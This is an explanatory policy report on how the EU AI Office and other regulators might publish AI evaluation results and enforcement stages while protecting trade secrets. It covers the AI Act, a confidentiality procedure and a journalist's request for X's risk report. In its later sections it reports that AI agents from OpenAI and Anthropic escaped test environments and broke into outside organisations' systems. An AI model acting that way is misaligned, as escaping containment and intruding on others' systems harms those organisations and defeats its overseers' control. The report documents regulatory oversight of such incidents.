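# Publishing AI evaluation results and enforcement status while protecting business secrets

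## What regulators learn about AI models, and who may see it

A few companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments have begun to collect evidence on the serious harm these models could do, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. In the European Union, this work is the responsibility of the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. Britain and the United States run public institutes that test models by agreement with the companies. California and New York have passed laws under which large developers send risk summaries to the state.

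Most of this evidence is not public. Some of it must stay confidential because publishing it would help a competitor or a criminal, but some is withheld because nobody has decided whether it needs to be. The practical problem is deciding which parts a regulator could publish, which it may withhold and for how long, and how a parliament or a newspaper could check the regulator's work in the meantime.

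### Two gaps in knowledge

Economists call it information asymmetry when one side of a transaction knows much more than the other. AI regulation has two such gaps, because developers know more about their models than regulators do, and regulators know more than the public.

AI developers know more about their models than regulators do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the evidence for policymakers, a developer knows what data it trained a model on, what safety problems arose during development and how the model did on internal tests, and much of this is never shared outside the company. Outsiders cannot easily recreate this knowledge, since a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. The leading companies also use more capable systems internally than the ones they sell. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026)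 describes a circular problem in regulating these internal systems. To show that a law covers one, a regulator needs to know how much computing power went into it, what it can do and how it is used. But the regulator has no power to demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies.

Voluntary promises do not fill this gap. One developer's policy said only that it would "aim to share" information with governments about a model that posed a serious unmitigated risk, and that this information "may include" evaluation results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the developer half marks for information sharing.

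Regulators know more than the public. California's law (SB 53) and New York's (the RAISE Act) both require large developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and both treat those summaries as confidential. Everyone else has to rely on what companies choose to publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of openness and found that the average had fallen from 58 in 2024 to 40. Part of that fall may be because the 2025 edition changed the indicators and added companies, but some of it reflects a real drop in disclosure. For example, AI21 Labs, one of the higher scorers, disclosed the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

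If a regulator obtains more information from companies but publishes no more than before, it narrows the gap between what it knows and what the companies know, but widens the gap between what it knows and what the public knows. Outsiders who see nothing cannot tell whether the regulator looked and found no problem or never looked.

### Six layers of information

"Publish the results" is too loose a demand, because a case contains several kinds of information and they carry very different risks. Take an invented company, Halvorsen, and its invented model, Tern. A regulator's file on Tern would hold six layers:

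1. **That a case exists.** The regulator is examining a frontier model.
2. **Whom it concerns.** The company is Halvorsen and the model is Tern.
3. **What it is about.** The regulator wants to know whether Tern's safeguards stop it from helping with biological weapons.
4. **The outcome.** The safeguards failed on 9% of the test requests, and the regulator told Halvorsen to fix them.
5. **The method.** Specialists sent Tern 400 requests over three weeks, and two people scored each answer.
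6. **The underlying evidence.** The file holds the requests, Tern's answers and Halvorsen's internal documents.

The same layers apply to tests and enforcement actions. An enforcement action also has a status to report, which is the stage it has reached. It may start with a request for information, a formal demand for documents or answers. Later stages can include an opened proceeding, preliminary findings (a provisional statement of the suspected breaches, sent to the company for reply), a decision and an appeal. A regulator can announce the stage without revealing anything from the evidence.

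*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) sets out similar levels of public disclosure for independent evaluators who work inside a company. At the lowest level, the public learns nothing. At the next, it learns that a review took place, who the developer was, and the review's purpose and dates, which corresponds to the first three layers here. A summary report adds the main findings, the access the evaluators had and the limits of their work. A detailed report adds the supporting evidence.

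The paper points out that if disclosure stops at the second rung, readers may take the fact of a review as a sign that all is well. An outcome is also hard to interpret without the method. A 9% failure rate against specialists who tried for three weeks is a different finding from 9% against casual users. Even a short public statement therefore needs something from the fifth layer, such as how long the testers had and what they could access.

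### Four audiences

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) treats what to disclose and to whom as the two core issues in any disclosure rule. Four audiences matter in deciding who may see each layer of a regulator's file.

The company under examination sees much of what the regulator learns. If it faces a possible penalty, it has a right of access to the file so that it can defend itself. Journalists and campaigners do not have this right, and they sometimes confuse the right of access to the file with the separate laws on public access to documents.

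A confidentiality ring is a small named group, usually outside lawyers and experts, who may read unredacted documents but may not pass them to their client. An oversight body, such as a parliamentary committee, may be able to read sensitive material in private. Its members cannot repeat what they read, but they can tell voters whether the regulator's public summary was fair.

The public has the least access to this information, but the California authors argue that policy should often put the public first. They say citizens, journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to spot a technology's harms, especially as governments have limited resources.

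*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that specialists at a workshop favoured sharing general insights widely and keeping detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies, with access depending on security clearance or legal mandate. The workshop dealt with models of risk rather than enforcement files, but the problem of deciding who may see how much detail is much the same.

### What counts as a business secret

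Companies' most common objection to publication is that a document contains business secrets, which here means the same as trade secrets. The term has a legal definition, which does not cover everything a company would prefer to keep confidential.

EU countries long protected trade secrets unevenly. Directive (EU) 2016/943, the Trade Secrets Directive, gave them a common definition for the first time, as Dubey (2026), in *Trade Secret Protection in the European Union*, explains. In Article 2 the European Union sets three conditions, and information has to meet all of them:

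- People who normally deal with that kind of information do not generally know it and cannot readily get it.
- It has commercial value because it is secret.
- The person lawfully in control of it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

According to WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, the wording follows the TRIPS Agreement, the world trade treaty on intellectual property. American law is similar. Under the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must have independent economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out. Both definitions cover much more than source code. The preamble to the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) mentions information on customers and suppliers, business plans and market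 research.

The protection applies only to improper taking, so a rival who discovers the same thing independently has done nothing wrong in either the EU or the US. More important for regulators, Article 1 of the Directive leaves other disclosure rules intact, including those that oblige companies to reveal trade secrets for reasons of public interest and those that allow public authorities to disclose what businesses have submitted to them. Whether a regulator may publish a passage containing a business secret therefore depends on the law the regulator works under, which for the AI Office includes the AI Act's confidentiality article.

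A bad test result is harder to classify. Halvorsen could argue that keeping its 9% failure rate secret has commercial value, since customers might leave if they saw it. Neither definition explicitly rules this out. But it would stretch the idea a long way, because the value would come from keeping buyers ignorant of a defect, not from know-how that Halvorsen could exploit. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed the same distinction for evaluators working inside AI companies. As Charnock and colleagues describe his proposal, a company could redact commercially sensitive material but not remove a finding simply because it was unfavourable.

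### Four other reasons for secrecy

Four further reasons often travel under the label "commercially confidential", although none of them depends on a trade secret.

Some details about a model would help people misuse it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) gives the example of a safeguard's filters and thresholds, which evaluators need to test the safeguard properly but an attacker could use to get around it. The paper suggests letting evaluators view these details under monitoring and for a limited time. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) treats the risk of misuse and commercial confidentiality as separate reasons for withholding material.

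If a regulator publishes its test questions, they can end up in developers' training data, and the next model may then do well because it has seen the answers. Outsiders would struggle to detect this. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported.

Disclosure can harm an open investigation, because a company that knows what a regulator is about to look at can prepare for it. Even a predictable timetable may give a developer time to curate documents or influence how staff behave, which is one reason nuclear and food inspectors turn up unannounced.

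Publishing an early suspicion can damage a company unfairly, because the suspicion may turn out to be wrong. Customers and investors will react to it anyway, and a later clearance may get less attention than the original news.

These reasons cover different things and stop applying at different times. Suppose the regulator has finished its test of Tern and plans an unannounced follow-up visit to see whether Halvorsen has fixed the problem.

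| Item in the file | Main reason to withhold it | When that reason ends |
|---|---|---|
| Tern's weights, the numbers that training produced and that make up the model | Business secret | When Halvorsen releases them or they lose their commercial value |
| The design of the safeguard, including its weak point | Misuse | When Halvorsen, and any other developer with the same weakness, has fixed it |
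| The 400 test requests | Spoiling the test | When the regulator stops using them |
| The date of the follow-up visit | Harm to the investigation | On the day of the visit |
| The 9% failure rate | Unfair damage | When Halvorsen has replied and the regulator has reached a decision |

Marking the whole file confidential would keep the date of the visit secret for years after it stopped mattering to anyone.

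There can be more than one reason to withhold the same information. Tern's weights could remain dangerous long after a newer model had made them commercially worthless. Attackers who knew the failure rate might be tempted to keep trying, which would justify withholding it until the repair was finished. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* offers a workable way to handle such delays, which is to record now that a restriction exists and why, then release the material once the risk has fallen or a fix is in place. Commercial concerns can also shrink with time. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, suggest that developers tell regulators and auditors at once how an internal model relates to their public ones, and tell everyone else after a short delay.

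### The case for publishing and the case for secrecy

The California report makes the strongest general case for each side. Governor Gavin Newsom asked for it in September 2024. It came out in June 2025 and did not back any particular bill.

Its argument for publication draws on the history of the tobacco and oil industries. Solid evidence that smoking caused lung cancer emerged in the 1950s. The tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm, but they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The first federal rule, in 1966, required a single line on cigarette packets. ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company continued to describe such projections as speculative. Bommasani and colleagues argue that in both industries the people with the best evidence had a financial interest in hiding it, and that regulation and public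 welfare suffered. They do not attribute the same motives to AI companies.

These histories are most relevant to the gap between what a company knows and what its regulator knows. They are less relevant when the regulator already has the evidence and keeps it private. For that situation, the report's better argument is that outsiders can only act on harms they can see. Publication also lets buyers and rivals compare companies, which, according to the report, should reward the careful ones.

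The first argument for secrecy is that confidentiality brings regulators evidence they would otherwise never receive. The authors cite American aviation, where NASA collects confidential reports of safety incidents on behalf of the regulator. They also note signs of low compliance with even mandatory reporting in other fields, such as the reporting of vaccine reactions. A company or an engineer who expects a report to appear in the newspaper may write a vaguer one, or none. Publication also risks exposing an unfixed vulnerability or a genuine trade secret. Together, these concerns make a respectable argument for telling the government everything and the public little. The authors accept part of this argument, saying that companies could give sensitive commercial information to a government at little risk, provided that the government keeps it secure.

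They still favour more openness, because they think the conflict is mostly avoidable for now. Competitors already know some of what companies withhold, so publishing it would do little harm. A general description of a risk can be published without the details of a specific flaw. This is a judgement about an industry with immature habits, and the report does not measure how much disclosure has harmed anyone. But it fits the layers well. The need for candour is a strong reason to protect the underlying evidence, particularly where reporting is voluntary, but a much weaker reason to hide a case's existence or outcome.

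Someone also has to check whether claims of secrecy are justified. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes a rule for papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, that a regulator could adapt. Authors who cannot share their evidence would still have to state publicly what they claim, why they are restricting the evidence and why a lesser restriction would not be enough. A confidential panel would check whether material under controlled access was sensitive enough to justify that restriction. Authors could not use fully closed evidence to support a claim that a model was below a danger threshold or that its safeguards were adequate.

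## The EU AI Act: confidentiality rules and the first information requests

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from a provider and test a model from the inside, and the Commission can fine the provider. Within a month, the Commission had sent formal questions to more than 30 companies. The Act and its procedural rules set out in detail how the Commission must protect what companies send it, but contain little on what it should tell the public.

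### What the Act protects and what it makes public

Article 78 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission and anyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain in their work. They must protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, including source code. They must also protect the effectiveness of investigations, public and national security, the conduct of legal proceedings, and classified information. They may request only the data they strictly need, and must delete it once they no longer need it.

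Article 78 covers information that authorities obtain. A request for information is the Commission's own action, so the article does not obviously cover the fact that one was sent. The Commission could still argue that announcing a request would hamper an investigation. Article 78 also makes an exception for the situations in Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive, which include journalism and public-interest whistleblowing. This exception helps a person who reveals a secret but does not oblige the Commission to reveal one.

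Article 52(6) does require the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the EU's nearest category to frontier models, and to keep it up to date without exposing trade secrets. It is unclear whether the list exists yet. It would help outsiders follow enforcement, because the providers of these models have extra duties under Article 55, such as assessing and reducing risks and reporting serious incidents. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that these providers received additional questions in the first round. Anyone with the list could have made a good guess at which providers these were.

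Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers can also sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. The July 2025 version commits signatories with systemic-risk models to publish summaries of their safety framework and of their report on each model, where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The model summary describes, at a high level, the safeguards and the results of the company's own risk assessment. Signatories give the AI Office the fuller report, but they may cut from the public summary anything that would weaken a safeguard or expose sensitive commercial information.

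### A case from request to fine

In the invented case of Halvorsen and its model Tern, the AI Office would normally start with a request for information under Article 91. According to a law firm's account on Mondaq, a request must state its legal basis and purpose, identify the information the Commission wants, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Halvorsen would learn roughly what concerns the AI Office from the request. Others would learn of the request only if the Commission or Halvorsen disclosed it.

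Accounts differ on what happens if Halvorsen ignores the request. The law firm says it risks a fine straight away. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* says the Commission would first send a new request and could fine the company if it ignored that one too. The August 2026 requests were titled "Simple request for information", which fits Euractiv's account better.

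If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate Tern under Article 92, or appoint independent experts to do it. Under Article 93 the Commission can ask Halvorsen to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. If Halvorsen offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding. Article 101 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

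The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which has applied since 10 August, sets out the steps towards a fine. The Commission opens proceedings and sends Halvorsen its preliminary findings. Halvorsen then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages. The Commission either fines Halvorsen or closes the proceedings by a formal decision. It can reopen them, for example if Halvorsen misled it.

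| Step | What Halvorsen learns | What the public learns | Which text decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information | The purpose, the questions and the deadline | What officials or Halvorsen volunteer; in 2026, the topics and a rough number of companies | AI Act, Articles 78 and 91 |
| Evaluation | What access it must give, and which outside experts will take part | What officials or Halvorsen volunteer | AI Act, Articles 78 and 92; regulation, Articles 2 to 4 |
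| Measures or commitments | What it must change, or which of its promises now bind it | What officials or Halvorsen volunteer | AI Act, Articles 78 and 93 |
| Opening of proceedings | That it may face a fine | The regulation requires no announcement | Regulation, Article 5 |
| Preliminary findings | The suspected breaches and, on request, the file | The regulation requires no publication | AI Act, Article 101; regulation, Articles 7 to 9 |
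| Fine or closure | The decision | The regulation requires no publication | AI Act, Article 101; regulation, Article 6 |

The Commission can ask questions, evaluate a model and request measures before it opens proceedings. The case against Halvorsen could therefore go through an information request and a test, and end in binding commitments before the Commission opens proceedings. Even if the Commission promised to announce all proceedings it opens, the public would not hear of this case.

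Businesses that build a general-purpose model into their own products can complain to the AI Office about the model's provider. If a complaint leads to proceedings, the Commission must let the complainant comment before closing them, so the complainant may know more about the case than other outsiders.

### Getting access to a model

Before August, the Commission depended on companies' goodwill for access to their models. In spring 2026 it was discussing access to new models that had raised cybersecurity concerns, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos. OpenAI offered access to its new model unprompted, and the Commission then had to work out who would use it. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* names three candidates: the AI Office, its parent department in the Commission, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

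Anthropic was harder to persuade. In May, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier spoke of "good exchanges" with the company but would not speculate on whether they would lead to access, KFGO reported. Anthropic also declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA to discuss Mythos, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes Regnier as saying the Commission would ensure it got access, "if needed", once its powers began in August. By June, Anthropic had offered ENISA access, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

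Agence Europe's article also covers a parliamentary question from Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, who asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, replied that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit.

During these talks the Commission named both companies and described how far it had got with each. It became more guarded once it could issue formal demands. This makes some sense, because an offer of voluntary access implies no suspicion. But its earlier openness shows that officials can say how far their dealings with a named company have got without revealing business secrets.

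Article 2 of the European Commission's regulation lets the Commission order access that it previously had to negotiate. The Commission's decision must specify the technical means, conditions and deadline for access. The Commission can ask for the source code, the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during use. It can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and more. The provider may not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation.

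The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the test. Without this power, Halvorsen could read the 400 test requests in its own logs and train Tern to refuse them. But with the logs off, the AI Office may hold the only full record. Halvorsen would have to rely on that record if it disputed the 9% failure rate. Outsiders would have nothing to check, so it is more important that the AI Office publishes how it tested the model along with any result.

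Outside experts must keep what they see confidential. The Commission must also check whether they have had contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. Halvorsen can object to an expert it considers unsuitable, so it has to know who the experts are. Each expert must also declare their interests under the rules for the scientific panel, a group of independent specialists who advise on the Act. The preamble to the panel's regulation, on EUR-Lex, calls for those declarations to be public, so the public might also learn who the experts are. The 2026 regulation does not specify whether the declaration of an expert who joins a single evaluation should be public too.

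### Who may read the file

Halvorsen can ask to see the Commission's file only after it receives the preliminary findings. It then gets every document the findings mention, with other people's secrets removed. The file might contain evidence from a rival or a complaint from a business customer.

Everything else goes to a confidentiality ring. Halvorsen chooses its members, who may include lawyers, economists and technical experts but not Halvorsen's own employees. A member who takes a job with Halvorsen or a competitor during the investigation or in the three years after it must tell the Commission and give an assurance that they no longer have the documents. Members can ask for a redacted copy of a document to show Halvorsen within a week of getting access, but the Commission should agree only if Halvorsen cannot defend itself without it.

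In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from the confidentiality ring if the likely harm to whoever supplied it outweighs its importance to the defence. The Commission does not give access to its own internal documents or those of the scientific panel.

The public gains nothing directly from this. Halvorsen may use the documents only in this case or related ones, so it cannot give a rival's evidence to a newspaper. If a journalist requests them under the law on public access to documents, the Commission may invoke a general presumption of non-disclosure, which lets it refuse a whole category of documents without examining each one. The ring is evidence that the Commission trusts some outsiders with unredacted material under strict conditions, but the regulation offers that arrangement only to the defence.

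### Challenging a claim of secrecy

Article 9 of the European Commission's regulation gives the Commission a procedure for dealing with companies that mark too much as secret. The Commission can require whoever supplied a document to identify the passages they consider confidential. It can then set a deadline for them to:

- justify the claim for each document or part of a document
- supply a non-confidential version with clear redactions
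- describe briefly, in terms the Commission can share, what each redaction covers.

A company that fails to do this may lose the protection, because the Commission may then treat the material as not confidential.

The Commission may also reject a claim if it decides that the passage is not confidential or that there is an overriding interest in disclosing it. It has to tell the company, which then has a week to object. If the company objects, the Commission can issue a reasoned decision with a disclosure date at least another week away. So if Halvorsen blacked out the 9% figure, the Commission could make it explain why a failed test is a business secret. If the explanation was poor, the figure could be disclosed within a few weeks.

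The regulation does not require the Commission to publish the opening of a case, its preliminary findings or the closure, but Article 9 provides much of what it would need to publish them safely. The Commission can even set a deadline for people to point out secrets in its own decisions. This makes most sense if someone outside the case will read the decision, although it would also protect a rival whose secrets appear in a decision addressed to Halvorsen.

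This reading has limits. The Commission "may" demand justifications and redacted copies, but does not have to. The preamble explains disclosure in terms of the company's right to defend itself, and the regulation does not define an overriding interest or say that the public's need to know counts as one. More importantly for 2026, the confidentiality rule in Article 9 covers material that the Commission obtained for proceedings it has opened. Answers to information requests made before then fall under Article 78 of the Act, which, in the 2024 wording, sets out no such procedure for testing a company's confidentiality claims. All the known activity of 2026 took place at this earlier stage, where the Commission's tools for testing those claims are weakest.

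Announcing that a case exists is much easier because it requires none of these tools. Article 9 protects documents only "in so far as they contain business secrets or other confidential information", and the date of a request or of the opening of proceedings need not reveal either. The Commission has to track these dates anyway, so a public log could use them. It can fine a provider only within five years of the breach, but this period restarts when it requests information, requests access to a model, invites the company to a structured dialogue or opens proceedings. The total cannot normally exceed ten years.

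### How the public learned of the first requests

News of the requests came out through an interview, a LinkedIn post and a press briefing. On 26 August 2026 Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. She confirmed that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests, but did not name them. She said some providers had received none because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether the Commission had contacted them, and none replied immediately.

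On the same day, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. Virkkunen posted about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend. On 1 September, Regnier told reporters that they dealt with safety and security, and with copyright. The Commission would not name the recipients or say which countries they were based in, and Boursorama (2026) gives no reason for the refusal.

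Sources disagree about when the requests went out. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, gives 24 August, and the law firm on Mondaq gives 29 August. The later date cannot be right, because Euractiv and Borak had both reported the requests by 26 August. Monday 24 August also fits Virkkunen's "this week". The law firm may have made the mistake because 29 August fell on the weekend of her LinkedIn post.

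The number is less clear. Euractiv and the law firm use "more than 30" for the copyright requests alone, while Borak and Boursorama use it for all the requests. A short notice from the Commission would have settled both points.

The Commission disclosed more about what it asked. On safety, it asked how providers protect their models from theft by people or by AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. The copyright requests went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

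Publishing the names of the companies that received the safety questionnaire would do little harm, because it went to the leading developers and implies little about any of them. A copyright request does imply that the company has fallen short, but the training summary is supposed to be public, so anyone can already check which providers have not published one. Naming a company that had merely ignored an informal letter would reveal more, so there would be a better case for waiting until it had replied.

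### OpenAI and Anthropic

Virkkunen's interview followed several incidents that summer. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then revealed that its models had entered three organisations' systems during tests. Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. A month later, Regnier would say only that the Commission was in close contact with both companies.

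dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported the same on 12 October, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) followed on 14 October. According to a summary of the Euronews report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office sent its requests after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient.

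Constantin (2026) noted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that Virkkunen spoke in Dublin on the day of the Euronews report but did not name the companies. She had also addressed a special meeting of the scientific panel on 9 October. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page lists the meeting's subjects, including loss of control over models and how far people can still monitor them. Euronews reported the experts' warnings about inadequate security at leading laboratories and incidents that may go unreported.

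Virkkunen first named both companies on the record in November, when she told four journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had sent the companies specific questions the previous Friday, 6 November. It asked how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. She said the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission lacked an overall picture, partly because companies do not always know what their own agents are doing. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press.

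That admission strengthens the case for publication. Journalists knew about some incidents before the regulator did, whereas people arguing about secrecy usually assume that the regulator knows everything and must decide how much to pass on. If companies had to publish at least a short notice of each serious incident, the AI Office could more easily spot those missing from its own reports.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the November questions also covered how the companies had changed their safety practices and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that both companies replied on 24 November and that each received two requests.

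On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps that month or in January. Its sources asked for anonymity because the information was confidential. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

The number of requests is uncertain. Bloomberg's sources say the Commission approached the companies in October about the incidents, whereas Virkkunen dated her specific questions to November. The October reports may describe a separate request, or they may name the companies that received the general request from August.

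### Does the Act cover a test that escapes?

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development on models that are not yet on the market. OpenAI and Anthropic were testing their models when the incidents happened. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to testing. He also thought it was a stretch to say a company had put an agent into service when the agent escaped during development.

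The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) points out that it is unclear how this applies to a model that breaks out of a closed test. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, asked the Commission to explain its interpretation as soon as possible.

The press has so far reported three versions of the argument for applying the Act. In September the Commission told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Lagodinsky replied that this was not enough for legal certainty. In October an unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but could if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. In December Bloomberg's sources suggested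 that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

These arguments could lead to different results. If an agent escaped and harmed only an American company, the October argument would probably not apply, but the other two might. Developers and anyone trying to judge whether the Commission is enforcing the law need to know which argument it accepts. The Commission may not want to commit itself before a case reaches court. But its general interpretation of the Act is not a company's business secret, and it could publish that interpretation without mentioning any company.

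Scannell also told MLex that the AI Office cannot keep a model off the European market and can do no more than impose fines. But Article 5 of the European Commission's regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures in urgent cases, even before it opens proceedings, and these can include preventing a provider from making a model available. His practical concern that a banned model might remain available on the internet is harder to answer.

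### The arguments over discretion

The Commission's rules and officials' remarks suggest reasons for its approach, though it has not published a full defence. The preamble to its regulation cites the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which requires respect for confidentiality and for professional and business secrecy. Virkkunen told ECO that requests for information are always the first action, with an investigation as a possible next step. Naming every recipient could therefore make a routine question look like an accusation. It could also discourage the informal cooperation that, by her account, had spared some companies a request in August.

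The risk of unfair damage is real, but secrecy did not prevent it here. The companies' names leaked anyway, along with a confused account of how far the case had gone. Euronews wrote in October that the EU was "investigating" OpenAI and Anthropic. In December the Commission still said it had "only sent requests for information". Customers and investors had to work out for themselves whether the two descriptions meant the same thing. An official notice stating the stage of the case and explaining that a request is not a finding would have been fairer to both companies than a series of leaks.

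Outside critics have concentrated on whether the Commission will enforce the Act. The campaign groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain wrote an open letter to EU leaders, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, they ask the Commission to follow its requests with every power it has, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also object that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and want the EU to be able to verify providers' claims about matters such as computing power and evaluation results.

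The letter demands verification, which the AI Office could carry out in private. But the public would still have only the companies' summaries and could not tell which claims the AI Office had checked.

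## X's risk report: a journalist's request under EU transparency law

Outsiders who want more than companies' own summaries can ask the Commission for the documents it holds, but getting them can be hard. In September 2023 a journalist asked for a report by X, the social media platform formerly called Twitter, on the risks its service posed, and the Commission refused. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, spent more than 19 months on the case. In May 2026 the Ombudsman concluded that the refusal was maladministration, but the Commission still did not release the report.

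### The right to ask for documents

Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens, and any person or organisation based in a member state, a right to see documents held by the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission. The right covers documents these institutions receive as well as those they write, including what a company sends to them as its regulator. A reporter in San Francisco without EU citizenship would need a colleague in the EU to make the request.

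The European Commission's (2024) internal rules set out a two-stage procedure. The department responsible should reply within 15 working days, or 30 if the request is complex. If it refuses, the applicant has 15 working days to ask the Secretariat-General, the Commission's central administration, for a review. An applicant who is refused again can sue in the General Court or complain to the Ombudsman.

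The European Commission's *Report from the Commission on the application in 2025 of Regulation (EC)* (2026) counts 6,434 first requests and 697 requests for review. At the first stage, the Commission refused access outright in about 23% of cases and gave partial access in 49%. The exception protecting investigations made up 8% of the exceptions it applied at the first stage but 21.5% at the review stage. One likely reason is that applicants seek review more often when they are denied a whole file than when officials black out a few names.

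Article 4 of the regulation lists the permitted reasons for refusal. The two that matter most to companies under supervision allow the Commission to withhold a document if its release would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an inspection, investigation or audit. In both cases, the Commission must still release the document if there is an overriding public interest, meaning that the public benefit of disclosure outweighs the harm.

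Officials normally have to read the document and decide what harm each part would do. If the invented company Halvorsen had sent the Commission a 200-page safety report with real secrets on 30 pages, they would release the other 170. But the EU courts also allow a general presumption of non-disclosure for certain categories of documents, and officials can then refuse without examining the content at all. The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* gives four examples from judgments between 2010 and 2021:

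- files on State aid, the subsidies that governments give to companies
- documents that companies and the Commission exchange when it reviews a merger
- documents from the early stage of a dispute in which the Commission accuses a member state of breaking EU law
- documents from open investigations by OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office.

The laws behind these procedures give outsiders no right to see the file and require the Commission to keep it confidential. The courts reasoned that those limits would have little effect if anyone could get the same papers through a transparency request. An applicant can still rebut the presumption, at least in theory. The General Court confirmed this for State aid files in *Huhtamaki Holding Sàrl v European Commission* (2025), but the company seeking the documents lost its case.

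### Two refusals and a redacted report

X had to write its report under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Every year, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks of their services, including the spread of illegal content and harm to children. They send the report to the Commission, and an independent auditor checks whether they comply with the DSA. They must publish the report within three months of receiving the audit. They may remove confidential information from the public version, but must justify this to the Commission.

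The Commission received X's first report on 14 September 2023. Alexander Fanta, a journalist at the news outlet Follow the Money, asked for it 12 days later. The Commission refused on 8 November, citing X's commercial interests, and he asked for a review the next day.

In that application, *X's DSA risk assessment*, Fanta (2023) compared the report to a health inspector's report on a restaurant, which customers need to judge whether it is safe. He also argued that information X had supplied to show it met a public obligation could not be a business secret. That argument goes too far, because a company may have to reveal a real secret to show it complies. But he was right that the Commission had not explained how releasing this particular report would harm X.

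The Commission's first deadline for the review was 30 November 2023. If it had met that deadline, it would have had no open investigation to cite, because it only announced its formal investigation into X on 18 December, partly because of the contents of the risk report. It decided the review on 20 June 2024, more than seven months after Fanta had applied. It refused access on two grounds, commercial interests and the investigation, and claimed a general presumption against disclosure for both.

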